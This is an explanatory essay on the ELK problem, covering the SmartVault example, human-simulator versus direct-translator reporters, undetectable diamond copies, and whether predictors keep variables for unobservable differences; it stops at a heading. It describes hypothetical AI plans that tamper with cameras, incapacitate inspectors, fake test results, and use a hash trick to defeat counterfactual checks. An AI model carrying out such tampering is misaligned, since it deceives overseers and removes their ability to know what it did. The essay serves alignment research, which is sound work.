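# Letting a Predictor's Hidden Variables Answer Questions That No Observation Could Settle

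## Predictors, hidden variables and differences no observation can reveal

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety research problem of getting a machine-learning model to report facts that its internal calculations use but its normal output leaves out. Work on it usually starts from a predictor, a model trained to forecast observations, such as camera footage, from earlier observations and planned actions. Events off screen affect what a camera will show later, so an accurate predictor probably has to keep track of some things that never appear in the footage.

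A person could often find out the hidden fact another way, such as by walking into the room and looking. It is harder when no one could tell two states of the world apart however closely they looked, as with a real diamond and a perfect copy. A predictor could still have different internal values for the two, and one proposal is to let those values define the right answer when a person asks whether the diamond is real.

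### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. It uses an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds one diamond, to explain the problem. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because they work together in ways too complicated for a person to manage.

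The AI searches through many possible sequences of actions. For each one, the predictor uses the footage so far and the proposed actions to forecast what the camera will show. People, or a second model trained on their judgments, judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-looking forecast. Nobody has to understand the actions. A few are as simple as shutting a door on a burglar, but many are too intricate for a person to follow.

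The score in this arrangement depends only on the footage, so a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a recording, can score as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, and so would sending a person to inspect the vault and report what they find. But Christiano and colleagues treat that person as one more sensor, and in their worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the person and writes the report itself. People need an answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" that does not depend on how convincing the footage is.

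### How a predictor can carry a fact that the footage does not show

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by calculation in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, together with some probabilities. Each variable, or node, stands for something that could take different values: whether the diamond is in the room, say, or the voltage on a particular wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and the net lists how probable each value of a node is for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these numbers together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

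P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Running a net forwards is easy. One starts with the nodes that have no parents, draws a value for each according to its probabilities, and works down the arrows. Working backwards from an observation is much harder because many combinations of causes could have produced it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the planned actions, works out the probabilities of everything else, and uses these to forecast the second part of the video.

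A net with four nodes shows why this matters. The planned actions point to two nodes, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a picture of the diamond is in front of the lens", and both of those point to the video. If the actions remove the diamond and put up the picture, the correct forecast is a video of a diamond, and the net can reach it only through the picture node. If that node had the wrong value, the net would forecast an empty pedestal. The two middle nodes are latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain or forecast observations but that are not themselves observations.

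Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks do not contain a tidy diagram like this. They use it as a test case because a method for getting honest answers should at least work on a predictor this simple. They expect messier predictors to cause the same problems and probably more.

### Two ways to answer a question

The report models a person's picture of the world as a second Bayes net, whose nodes need not match the predictor's. The two may therefore have different ontologies. An ontology is the set of things and distinctions that a model or a person uses to describe the world. For example, a person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

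A reporter is an extra component that answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. People want it to be a direct translator, which applies the intended translation map. This map is a rule that assigns an answer in human terms to each state of the predictor's latent variables. For the diamond's location, the rule is easy to write: go through the points, find the diamond, and check which of the human options that point falls under. Training may instead produce a human simulator. It uses only the video, including the forecast part, and the planned actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

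The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 entries to a contest held in early 2022, compares the two reporters in a pair of worlds with identical camera footage. The diamond is safe in the first world, but in the second somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator reports in both worlds that the diamond is on the pedestal, while a direct translator reports that it is there in the first and gone in the second.

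Ordinary training does not guarantee a direct translator. People can label only the cases where they are confident of the answer, and if those labels are all correct, both reporters score perfectly. When a person labels a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

Few people would hesitate to say which reporter is right about the stolen diamond, because anyone who entered the vault could see that the pedestal is empty.

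### The perfect copy

Several researchers proposed to deal with tampering by giving people better instruments. One of Paul Christiano's replies, in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, was that some kinds of tampering would escape every possible sensor. In his example, an AI secretly builds many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from the outside. If the machines were good enough, they could reproduce the result of almost any experiment. Someone who broke an egg would hear it crack and see a yolk, because the machines would simulate the sound and make the yolk on demand.

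This is far-fetched, and Christiano claims only that it is possible. In practice, a small enough sensor might well catch the machines before they took over the room. But the example concerns a plan in which people notice nothing suspicious about the actions that build the machines, and Christiano holds that anyone who proposes a method must show that no such plan exists.

### Three grades of hiddenness

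The picture in front of the lens and the tiny machines both hide a change from the people watching, but to different degrees.

The picture hides the change from the installed sensors, but people would need only better equipment to detect it. A second camera behind the pedestal or an X-ray machine would show that the diamond is gone.

The tiny machines hide the change from any sensor people could build, either by supplying the readings that real objects would give or by interfering with the sensor. Even so, the fake room may have a different future from the real one. The machines might break down, the AI might stop running them, or the original diamond might turn up for sale in another city, so the change still alters the odds of what people may eventually see.

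A change can also have no effect on any later observation at all. Suppose that something replaces the carbon atoms of the diamond one at a time, over many years, with other carbon atoms in the same positions, while the old atoms drift away and mix with the air. Christiano and colleagues mention an atom-by-atom swap of this sort as a marginal example of undetectable robbery, in contrast to a thief who quickly substitutes a fake and runs off with the real stone. After the last atom is in place nothing has to keep up a pretence, since the new diamond behaves exactly as a diamond does. This is an unobservable difference in the strict sense: a difference between two world-states that would leave every observation a human could make from then on equally likely. In symbols, two states s and s′ differ unobservably if

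P(o | s, a) = P(o | s′, a)

for every course of action a that people could take from then on and every record of observations o that could result.

The condition is hard to meet. If the thief keeps the original in a safe, somebody may open the safe, and the equation fails. Christiano's machines may or may not meet the condition. He says they could reproduce *almost* any experiment, so they might get some wrong. If they never did, and no other effect of the swap ever reached a human observer, the fake room would differ unobservably from the real one.

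ELK, as Christiano and colleagues posed it, mostly does not cover such cases. They list informal signs that a model "knows" a fact it has failed to report. Two of the signs are that the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand and that it matters to the accuracy of the model's forecasts. The diamond with replaced atoms shows neither. Christiano and colleagues do not say that knowledge requires these signs, only that a case with all the signs on their list is a clear failure. Somebody could therefore solve ELK as they posed it and still be unable to answer the question about the copy.

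### Traces and causes

A change that leaves no trace still has causes, and the predictor may have access to them, since the planned actions are among its inputs. If those actions include the steps that make the copy, the net can have an arrow from the actions to a node for "this diamond is a copy", even though no arrow leads from that node to any later footage.

Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the copying procedure works 99 times in 100. Given the actions, the net assigns a probability of 0.99 to a copy. All the footage that comes in later is equally likely whether the procedure worked or not, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the figure where it was:

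P(copy | actions, footage) = P(copy | actions) × P(footage | copy, actions) / P(footage | actions) = 0.99

The fraction on the right equals 1 because the footage is equally likely with or without a copy. Suppose a person watches the same footage, cannot make sense of the actions, and starts out thinking that one diamond in a thousand is a copy. If the footage gives this person no evidence either, their estimate will stay at one in a thousand. That is very far from the predictor's estimate, and nothing either of them could observe later would make the two agree.

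Other differences leave no traces and have no recorded causes. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which is unconnected to any other answer people might use to check a reporter. If the planned actions don't affect it either, a predictor can rely only on its starting assumptions. The worry in the contest review is that a reporter could answer such questions in whatever way suited its training objective. The footage can also fail to settle whether tampering has taken place, but in that case the planned actions may still settle it.

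Christiano and colleagues rely heavily on causes of this kind. They most want a reporter to be able to tell whether a reassuring scene has a normal history or an abnormal one. For example, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people on screen might be automata. A fake could have looked like almost anything, and it looks right only because someone deliberately made it look that way.

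In one of their examples, somebody removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place, and at 7:06 a person asks whether this is the same chair. They think it would be plainly wrong to reply that the chair has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because somebody chose the replacement to match. They say the reply would still be wrong if the chair had been replaced piece by piece, though it would then be less clear whether "the same chair" applies.

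They treat a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch in a similar way. One can ask where it came from, even though the arrangement of its atoms may not settle whether it is really a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which came from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that grew before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured one has no such ancestry. Whether a diamond is the original is likewise largely a question about the past, and two pasts can differ even if everything that follows them is the same.

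### Why better instruments do not define the answer

In the case of the picture in front of the lens, we can define the right answer without the predictor's variables, as whatever a person would conclude with better instruments. A person with an X-ray machine would correctly conclude that the pedestal is empty.

Installing real extra sensors adds little to this idea. Someone could keep the sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings to the people who label the data. But Christiano points out that a human simulator can adapt by predicting the readings of all the sensors, including the extra ones, and reporting what a person would infer from them. This may take little more computation than it did before.

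The more ambitious version uses sensors that nobody has built. People install many randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Then they give the model descriptions of any number of imaginary sensors, and a person judges the situation from all the forecasts together. The Alignment Research Center raises two difficulties. One is that every sensor in the training data existed. A model with an accurate picture of the world may treat the description of a missing sensor as evidence that something odd has happened to the data, and forecast whatever would appear in the data in that case. If it instead makes its forecasts as though the sensor exists, despite strong evidence that it doesn't, they may be just as strange.

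The other difficulty remains even if the forecasts are faultless. If the imaginary sensor had been in the room, the AI would have found it and tampered with it, as it did with the other sensors. The correct prediction of what the sensor would have shown is therefore the tampered reading. A person who relies on such readings will conclude that the egg and the diamond are real, so the definition gives the wrong answer for the room full of tiny machines.

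If we stipulate a sensor that nothing can tamper with, the model must forecast a physically impossible situation, since no such sensor is possible in that room. The model never had to consider situations of that kind to forecast real footage. An AI faced with a tamper-proof sensor might also have chosen a different plan, and the sensor's reading would then reflect the results of that plan instead.

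Tamper-proofing would not help with the diamond whose atoms were replaced. An instrument switched on after the last replacement gives the same readings for the copy as for the original. A careful person would conclude that they cannot tell which it is, while a less careful one would say "original" both times. An instrument running during the replacement could have recorded it, but then the difference would be observable. A device that lights up whenever a diamond is not the original would not help either, because its designer would first have to decide which diamonds count as original.

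Labels from people leave the same gap. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, a reader imagines two worlds. People in one take "Is there a diamond in the room?" at face value, while people in the other use it to mean "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" Nobody in either world knows how to set up a situation in which the two meanings call for different answers, so both worlds produce identical training data, and a reporter trained on that data could learn either meaning. After an ordinary theft, somebody may eventually find the empty pedestal and learn that the reporter was answering the wrong question, but if the difference is unobservable, nobody will ever find out.

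One response is that the question about the copy has no answer. The proposal to use the predictor's latent variables assumes instead that "original" or "copy" can be the right answer. That assumption needs an account of what makes the answer right when the labels, the instruments and every future observation are the same in both cases.

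## The definition stated exactly

Under the latent-variable definition, the right answer to the question "Is the diamond the original or a copy?" is what the translation map produces from the predictor's latent variables. Instrument readings and later footage matter only if they change the probabilities of those variables.

### The formula

Let *a* stand for the course of action, including any tests people carry out afterwards, and *o* for the record of observations. *Z* stands for all the predictor's latent variables, and *z* for one complete setting of them, such as "the stone is a copy, the camera works and the door is shut". The predictor supplies P(z | a), the probability of a setting given the actions alone, and P(o | z), the probability of a record of observations given that setting. Each setting includes whatever the actions brought about, so the observations depend on the actions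 only through *z*.

When observations come in, Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(z | a, o) = P(z | a) × P(o | z) / P(o | a)

The denominator is the sum of P(z′ | a) × P(o | z′) over every setting z′, which makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Let *t* be the translation map, so that t(z) is either "original" or "copy". To get the probability of an answer, one adds up the probabilities of all the settings that *t* sends to it:

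P(answer | a, o) = sum of P(z | a, o) over every z with t(z) = answer

The right answer is this whole distribution, so it may be "a copy, with probability 0.9" and not a plain yes or no.

We have to add the probabilities of all the settings that translate to the same answer before choosing the most probable answer. Suppose a predictor tracks individual atoms, and has one setting for the untouched original, with probability 0.1, and ninety settings for copies that differ in tiny details, each with probability 0.01. Someone who translated only the most probable setting would answer "original", even though the settings for a copy have a total probability of 0.9.

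The definition needs a predictor, a variable that draws the distinction, and a map. If the difference is unobservable, the variable must have two settings, z₀ and z₁, that the map sends to different answers even though P(o | z₀) = P(o | z₁) for every record *o*. Some predictors have no such pair. *Is ELK enough?* argues that, with some reasonable kinds of predictor, even a direct translator would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" wherever the diamond was. The formula also takes the map as given and doesn't specify what makes one map the intended one.

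### A copy that passes every test

Suppose the AI proposes a long sequence of actions, a. According to the predictor, the sequence most likely runs a machine that takes the diamond apart and builds a copy in its place, so P(copy | a) = 0.9. With probability 0.1, the machine does nothing and the original stays where it was. Either way, the sequence ends by removing the machine, and nothing left behind shows whether it worked.

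People then test the stone. The tests are good but not perfect: an original passes each one with probability 0.98, and so does a copy. If the stone passes, the probability of a copy is

0.9 × 0.98 / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.882 / 0.98 = 0.9

If it fails, the probability is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.018 / 0.02 = 0.9

A hundred more tests would make no difference. Any mixture of passes and failures they produce is equally likely for an original and a copy, so its probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

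A person who thinks the sequence is routine maintenance starts by giving a copy a probability of 0.001. The factors cancel in the same way, so the person stays at 0.001 while the predictor stays at 0.9.

This depends on the pass rates being exactly equal. If copies passed with probability 0.97 instead of 0.98, and the stone was a copy, roughly 4,100 tests would on average raise the person's probability that it was a copy from 0.001 to 0.9. With equal rates, no number of tests would change that probability.

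The 0.9 therefore comes entirely from the predictor's account of causes and its prior, the probabilities it starts from. Suppose the machine works if and only if its settings are correct, and the actions do not determine whether the settings are correct. The account of causes is that correct settings lead to a copy, and the prior is a 0.9 probability that the settings are correct. With a prior of 0.5, the answer would be 0.5, and no test of the stone would change it.

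*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates ELK using causal diagrams and gives an everyday version of this. An AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and answers from its prior probability of wind, or from what the temperature and rainfall suggest. In the case of the copied diamond, there are no other observations to infer the answer from.

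### What a person would say, and what a test would have shown

A human simulator gives the person's answer to the same question, 0.001. It uses the latent variables only to forecast the footage, so it gives the same answer for any two settings that produce the same footage. The latent-variable definition can give different answers for those settings because the map applies to the settings themselves.

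The definition specifies which answer is right, but not how to train a reporter to give it. People would label stones like this one "original", and mistaken labels favour the human simulator. More generally, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the grader's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible at the training task, even when conditions change, will reproduce the grader's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

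Under the other rival definition, counterfactual observation, the right answer is what some test would have shown if anyone had carried it out. In the example, one more test of the finished stone multiplies both sides by another 0.98, so the person's probability stays at 0.001. An AI might design a cleverer experiment, but the Alignment Research Center points out that an experiment can itself do the tampering and so produce alarming evidence about a normal room.

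One might then count a room as suspicious only if a *short* experiment produces the alarming evidence. The Center's counterexample is an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps are enough to expose it. After 1,100 steps, exposing it takes 100, and someone could produce the same evidence in an untouched room about as quickly. The most thoroughly falsified room would then count as no more suspicious than an untouched one.

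Another version changes the actions instead of the test. A slightly different sequence of actions might have built the copy from tinted material, which anyone could see, and this would reveal what the actual sequence did. The Center replies that for some plans, no similar sequence reveals anything. An AI could first compute a hash of its next 50,000 actions, which is a short code that changes if any action changes. It could then install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. Changing any action would prevent the tampering, so every similar plan would look harmless. The latent-variable definition avoids this problem because it uses the predictor's variables for the actual plan.

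### Honest answers and right answers

The definition is closely related to Friedl and colleagues' account of honesty. They describe two causal models, one of the actual environment and one that represents the AI's beliefs. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's actual value in the environment. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the AI's own model, given what the AI observes.

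In the example, "copy" is the honest answer. If the machine did nothing this time, that answer is honest but untruthful. The latent-variable definition uses the same probabilities that Friedl and colleagues use to define honesty, but as the standard for a right answer. It keeps the probability of 0.9, whereas their definition keeps only the most probable value. It also needs a translation map, which their definition doesn't need because they assume that the AI's model and the environment have the same variables.

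The two standards provably agree when an AI is capable enough and in a position to guess the value correctly. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. Greater capability alone does not help with the stone. As long as nothing in the actions or the footage shows whether the machine's settings were correct, "copy" remains a guess that is wrong one time in ten, if there is a fact for it to be wrong about. The formula is compatible with both the view that the predictor's variables make the answer true and the view that they are only the best evidence for it.

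### The case for the definition

The most practical argument for the latent-variable definition is that it can distinguish between plans that produce the same observations. Suppose a second sequence of actions really is routine maintenance, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.001 that it replaces the original with a copy. Both plans lead to the same footage and test results. A human simulator gives 0.001 for both, so an AI that searches for plans people will approve of has no reason to prefer the second. The latent-variable definition gives 0.9 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Anyone who cares about keeping the original can use that difference to choose the second plan, and others can ignore it.

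People care about some differences of this kind. For example, Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to catch a kidnapping in which someone replaces the victim with a doppelganger. A real doppelganger would probably give himself away eventually, but even if he never did, few of the victim's friends would agree that the question of what had happened to the victim was empty.

A second argument is that the definition draws on knowledge the predictor needs anyway. Scientists often accept hidden things because they explain what is visible. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated place. The predictor's picture of the copying machine could have similar support. Perhaps the same machine has worked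 on stones with visible flaws that its copies lacked, and the footage showed that it succeeded nine times in ten. The predictor would then get its 0.9 for a stone nobody can check from the machine's success rate on stones that people could check.

This argument supports claims about the machine in general, not about the variable for this particular stone. Nobody will ever be able to observe the copy as Galle observed Neptune through a telescope. A predictor that put 0.001 in place of 0.9 for unflawed stones, and changed nothing else, would forecast all the tests equally well. The argument is therefore only as strong as the assumption that the machine works as often on flawless stones as on flawed ones, which is an ordinary assumption that most people would make.

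Christiano and colleagues have the intuition that a predictor "knows" about tampering with a camera, in a case where its forecast depends on the tampering. With the perfect copy, the forecast is the same whether or not the swap happened, so it gives no such support for saying that the predictor "knows" about the swap. The only remaining support is that the predictor's calculations identify the actions as a probable swap, while the person sees only maintenance.

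This is a limited kind of knowledge. The predictor gives 0.9 whether the machine works or fails, so its answer does not depend on what happens to the individual stone. Similarly, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of nine black balls and one white one has good reason to bet on black but doesn't know the colour of the ball in their hand. The intuition is stronger for a machine that almost never fails.

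### How far the 2021 proposal goes

Two appendices to *Eliciting latent knowledge* contain most of the formula's parts, but neither Christiano and colleagues nor Friedl and colleagues proposed the formula as a definition of the right answer.

The first describes a predictor that compresses each situation into a list of numbers, *z*, and generates footage from it. One part of the model gives probabilities for *z* based on the earlier footage and the actions, another revises them using the later footage, and a third gives the probability of the later footage for each *z*. The reporter receives a question and a single *z*, drawn at random from the revised probabilities, and answers as though that *z* described the world. Using a single *z* makes the answers easier to grade. If the diamond is in the room, a person can mark "no" as wrong, but may not know how to grade "yes, with probability 0.1".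 Over many draws for the copied stone, a direct translator would answer "copy" about nine times in ten.

The other appendix makes the sum over settings explicit. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together in steps. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain these counts by supposing there are objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid. It discards the histories that contradict the counts and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they total 1. To calculate the probability that an object is at a certain place and time, the intended translator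 finds the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that have that pattern there at that time.

An unobservable difference is easy to construct in this world. Four live cells in a square never change, and neither do four live cells placed above, below, left and right of a single dead one. If one of these patterns sits alone in its block and nothing ever runs into it, the count is always 4, whichever pattern it is. The counts never rule out either history, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the predictor's prior. The translator can still assign a probability to the square.

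Christiano and colleagues do not make such an answer right by definition. In the first appendix, people's judgments supply the score, and the designers hope that training will produce translation. They also say that they cannot precisely specify the translating functions, or even show that such functions must exist. Roughly, they picture the predictor's model and the person's model as both corresponding to reality, and a good translation as going from the predictor's model to reality and then to the person's model. On that picture, whether an answer is right depends partly on the world, which does not appear in the formula.

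Their examples show that they want more than a description of what is visible. In one, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a tiny machine has taken over the relevant part of his brain and produced the word. They consider it plainly wrong to report that Bob said it because he learned it in school. If Alice asks for a random number and a machine nudges Bob towards 7, however, they accept "randomness" as an explanation. The difference is that people have a rough idea of why someone would say "Paris", which the machine makes false, but they have no such idea about why someone would say 7.

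Christiano and colleagues list seven informal signs of knowledge, which are more restrictive. The table shows how each sign applies to two questions. The first is "Is there a picture in front of the lens?", asked when a picture hides an empty pedestal. The second is "Is this stone a copy?", from the example above.

| Sign that the model knows the answer | Picture in front of the lens | Copy that passes every test |
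|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | Yes | Mostly, though "original" has borderline cases |
| The rival answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes | No |
| The model understands how people use the words | It can | It can |
| The best forecast depends on the fact | Yes | No |
| Something in the model's calculations tracks the fact, and this improves its forecasts | Yes | It may track how likely a copy is, but this improves no forecast about the stone |
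| In this very case, the forecast scores much better than it would if the other answer were right | Yes | No, it scores the same |

The copy lacks the signs that involve observation or forecasting, so it falls outside the problem that Christiano and colleagues set, although their formalism would still give an answer for it.

A range of cases falls between the two columns. If copies passed each test with probability 0.97, the fact would have an observable effect and would matter to the forecast, but so little that a single test could hardly show it. The last sign, a much better score, would still be missing.

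## When a predictor has a variable for the difference

The latent-variable definition can give the answer "original" or "copy" only if the predictor has a variable that separates the two, and training on observations does not directly reward having one. In training, a predictor scores better when it gives more probability to the footage the camera records. That probability is P(o | a), the sum of P(z | a) × P(o | z) over every setting z of the latent variables.

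Suppose z₀ stands for an original and z₁ for a copy, and both make all footage equally likely. Together they contribute

[P(z₀ | a) + P(z₁ | a)] × P(o | z₀)

so only their total probability affects the score. A predictor that splits the total into 0.1 for an original and 0.9 for a copy does exactly as well as one with a single setting, "there is a stone on the pedestal". Training adjusts a model in whatever direction improves its score, and here neither creating the distinction nor removing it improves anything. Whether the variable exists depends on how the predictor computes its forecasts and on what else it has to forecast.

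### Merging states that predict the same future

Two states are predictively equivalent if they give every future observation the same probability under every future course of action. The difference between them is then unobservable, relative to what the predictor has to forecast. If it forecasts only one camera's images, two states can be equivalent for the predictor even though a person with an X-ray machine could tell them apart.

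A model that moves between hidden states and produces an observation at each step needs only one of any two equivalent states, s and s′. We can delete s′ and send every transition that led there to s instead. The forecasts do not change, because whatever would have followed s′ is exactly as likely to follow s. The model with the fewest states that makes these forecasts therefore has no equivalent pair, and so no variable that distinguishes "original" from "copy".

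Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, leads to a similar result, starting from the question of how much of the past a predictor has to remember. In *Computational Mechanics*, the physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield sort all the possible histories of a process into groups, called causal states. Two histories belong to the same group if they give every possible future the same probability. "Causal" here refers only to which futures tend to follow which pasts, not to the mechanism that connects them.

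A causal state groups histories that lead to the same forecast, so knowing the causal state gives as good a forecast as knowing the complete history. Any other grouping that forecasts equally well must split the causal states into smaller groups. A grouping that combined histories from two causal states would forecast worse, because its forecast would be a mixture of two different forecasts, and a mixture is more uncertain than its parts are on average.

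Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory that a grouping takes up by its entropy:

C = −sum of p × log₂ p over every group

where p is the probability of being in that group. Cutting a group into pieces that each have some probability always increases C, so the causal states are the smallest grouping that forecasts perfectly, and the only one of that size. (The theorem ignores histories with zero probability.) Suppose that half of all histories contain the plan that swaps the diamond, half contain routine maintenance, and everything afterwards looks the same. The causal states put both halves together and use 0 bits to remember the plan. A predictor that remembers which plan took place uses 1 bit and forecasts no better. The theorem allows a predictor to keep that bit, but gives no reason to expect it.

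The result is about forecasts that reach indefinitely far ahead. A predictor that only has to forecast the next ten minutes can merge even more. If a fake diamond will crumble in two years, the difference is observable, but a ten-minute predictor can treat the fake and the original alike.

It is also about models that summarise the past. Any number of hidden-state models can generate a process, as *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) notes. The one built from causal states is the smallest only among those in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state, and other models can be smaller. According to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017), generating a process never takes more stored information than predicting it, and may take less. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) shows that even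 for a very simple class of random two-symbol sequences, the smallest generator takes one of three forms, depending on the probabilities. Its hidden states therefore need not match the causal states. But the argument about deleting s′ applies to generators too, so the smallest one still has no equivalent pair.

### States made of predictions

The SmartVault's future also depends on what people do. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to systems that receive inputs. It groups pasts that lead to the same forecast of outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs, and it keeps the theory's founding assumption that only prediction matters.

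Another approach does without hidden states altogether. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, describe a system by a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. A test is a sequence of actions together with a sequence of observations, and each entry is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. Here is a small part of the table for the stone, which passes each inspection with probability 0.98 whether or not it is a copy:

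| History | Inspect once: pass | Inspect twice: pass both times | Inspect twice: pass, then fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap plan, machine removed | 0.98 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| Routine maintenance | 0.98 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |

The full table is infinite, but in many systems a few columns are enough to calculate all the others as weighted sums. Singh and Rudary's team call the tests in those columns core tests. A predictive state representation uses the predictions for the core tests as its state. Since the two rows are identical, the two histories lead to the same state, and the representation cannot record which one happened.

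A model with hidden states produces the same table by multiplying two smaller tables. The first gives the probability of each hidden state after each history, and the second gives the probability of each test result in each hidden state. "Original" and "copy" have identical rows in the second table, so treating them as separate states makes the model larger without letting it produce any new pattern of results.

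*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states the principle behind this approach: someone who knows the expected results of all possible tests knows everything there is to know about the system's state. If no test can distinguish the copied stone from the original, such a model can't represent the difference. That follows from a choice about what to model and tells us nothing new about diamonds. Engineers could have practical reasons to make that choice. Singh and colleagues argue that these models should be easier to learn because everything in them is observable, and they prove that the models can describe some systems that no finite hidden-state model can. A predictor of this kind could forecast perfectly without containing the P(z) that the latent-variable definition needs.

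### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

Merging can also remove distinctions that matter a great deal to people. *Is ELK enough?* imagines a plan that permanently tampers with every sensor, so that they show what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond can then no longer affect anything the predictor has to forecast. The predictor still has to forecast the diamond in the false footage. Since that diamond behaves just as an undisturbed one would, the predictor can reuse its existing diamond variable. If a thief then steals the real diamond, a direct translator will read that variable and report that the diamond is in the vault.

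The post suggests asking instead whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor can safely reuse the variable only if the tampering will last, so it needs to represent the tampering. Even this question may fail in a second example, where the plan is to build another AI that is cleverer than the predictor. The predictor cannot work out what that AI will do, only that the footage will look normal, much as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose but not which moves he will make. The predictor may then have no variable for the tampering either, and people would have to ask whether the plan would create an AI that *could* tamper.

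One commenter objected that an AI cannot carry out a deliberate betrayal using information it doesn't have. The reply was that the planner may be separate from the predictor and have information the predictor lacks. One suggestion was to have the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, which would give the reporter access to what the planner uses. The post does not claim that predictors are likely to reuse variables in this way. But such predictors would be accurate and slightly more efficient than ones that track both diamonds, so a method that has to work in the worst case must allow for them.

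### Why the difference may survive

So far the smallest model has been the one with the fewest states. This may not hold for a neural network, which stores a way of computing forecasts rather than a list of states, because a short set of rules can govern an enormous number of states. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor based on low-level physics could have a vast number of variables and still be very simple to describe, because every atom obeys the same few laws. If it simulated the copying machine atom by atom, it would separate the cases in which the machine worked from those in which it failed. To merge them afterwards, it would need an additional rule to determine when the difference had stopped mattering.

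Their Game of Life example lets us compare the two kinds of model exactly. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square. If a two-by-two block of live cells is alone in its square and nothing ever reaches it, the block never changes, so people will always see a count of 4.

Now suppose the block is at either column 200 or column 700 of the same square. The counts are identical at every step, but the cell-level model has different cells alive in the two cases. The translation map for the question "Is the object in the left half?" is easy to write, so the predictor has a variable for the difference, even though no count will ever depend on it.

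A two-by-two block can sit in 999 × 999 = 998,001 places within the square. If all are equally likely, the cell-level model uses about 19.9 bits to record the block's position, while a merged model would use none.

Both histories fit all the counts, so the odds of left against right stay the same as in the prior. If the prior is the same for all places, the latent-variable definition gives left a probability of 0.5. If the prior favours left by three to one, the probability is 0.75, and only the prior supports that answer.

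The block's history can provide better support. Suppose it formed when two gliders collided. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The counts show one glider entering the square from the left at step 400 and the total falling from 10 to 4 soon after step 1,200. In those 800 steps the glider covered about 200 columns, so the block is near column 200. The glider would have needed about 2,800 steps to reach column 700. Anyone who kept the old counts and knew a glider's speed could make the same calculation, but no later count would help someone who had lost the record.

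A model could safely merge the two places into one state only if nothing would ever reach the block. A glider that crossed column 700 might hit a block there and miss one at column 200, and from then on the counts could differ. So before merging the states, the predictor would have to compute what everything else on the grid would do. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation a computer can, so no procedure can decide, for every pair of grids, whether their counts will ever differ. If people could launch gliders, the two places would not be equivalent, because the definition covers every future action.

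The people in the example have their own coarser model, with seven kinds of object. One of its rules is that an "active" region turns into a still object of size 4 on 5% of steps. Using this model takes much less computation than tracking cells, but it replaces exact rules with rough frequencies. An exact model that merged equivalent states would need much more complicated rules than the three for cells.

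The cell-level model is short but slow to run, because it has to update a million cells in every square at every step, for many possible histories. A predictor with little computing time would have to take shortcuts, and these might merge the two places. We should therefore expect the variable to remain when a detailed simulation is simple to specify and the predictor has enough computing power to run it.

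### Two mechanisms, one value

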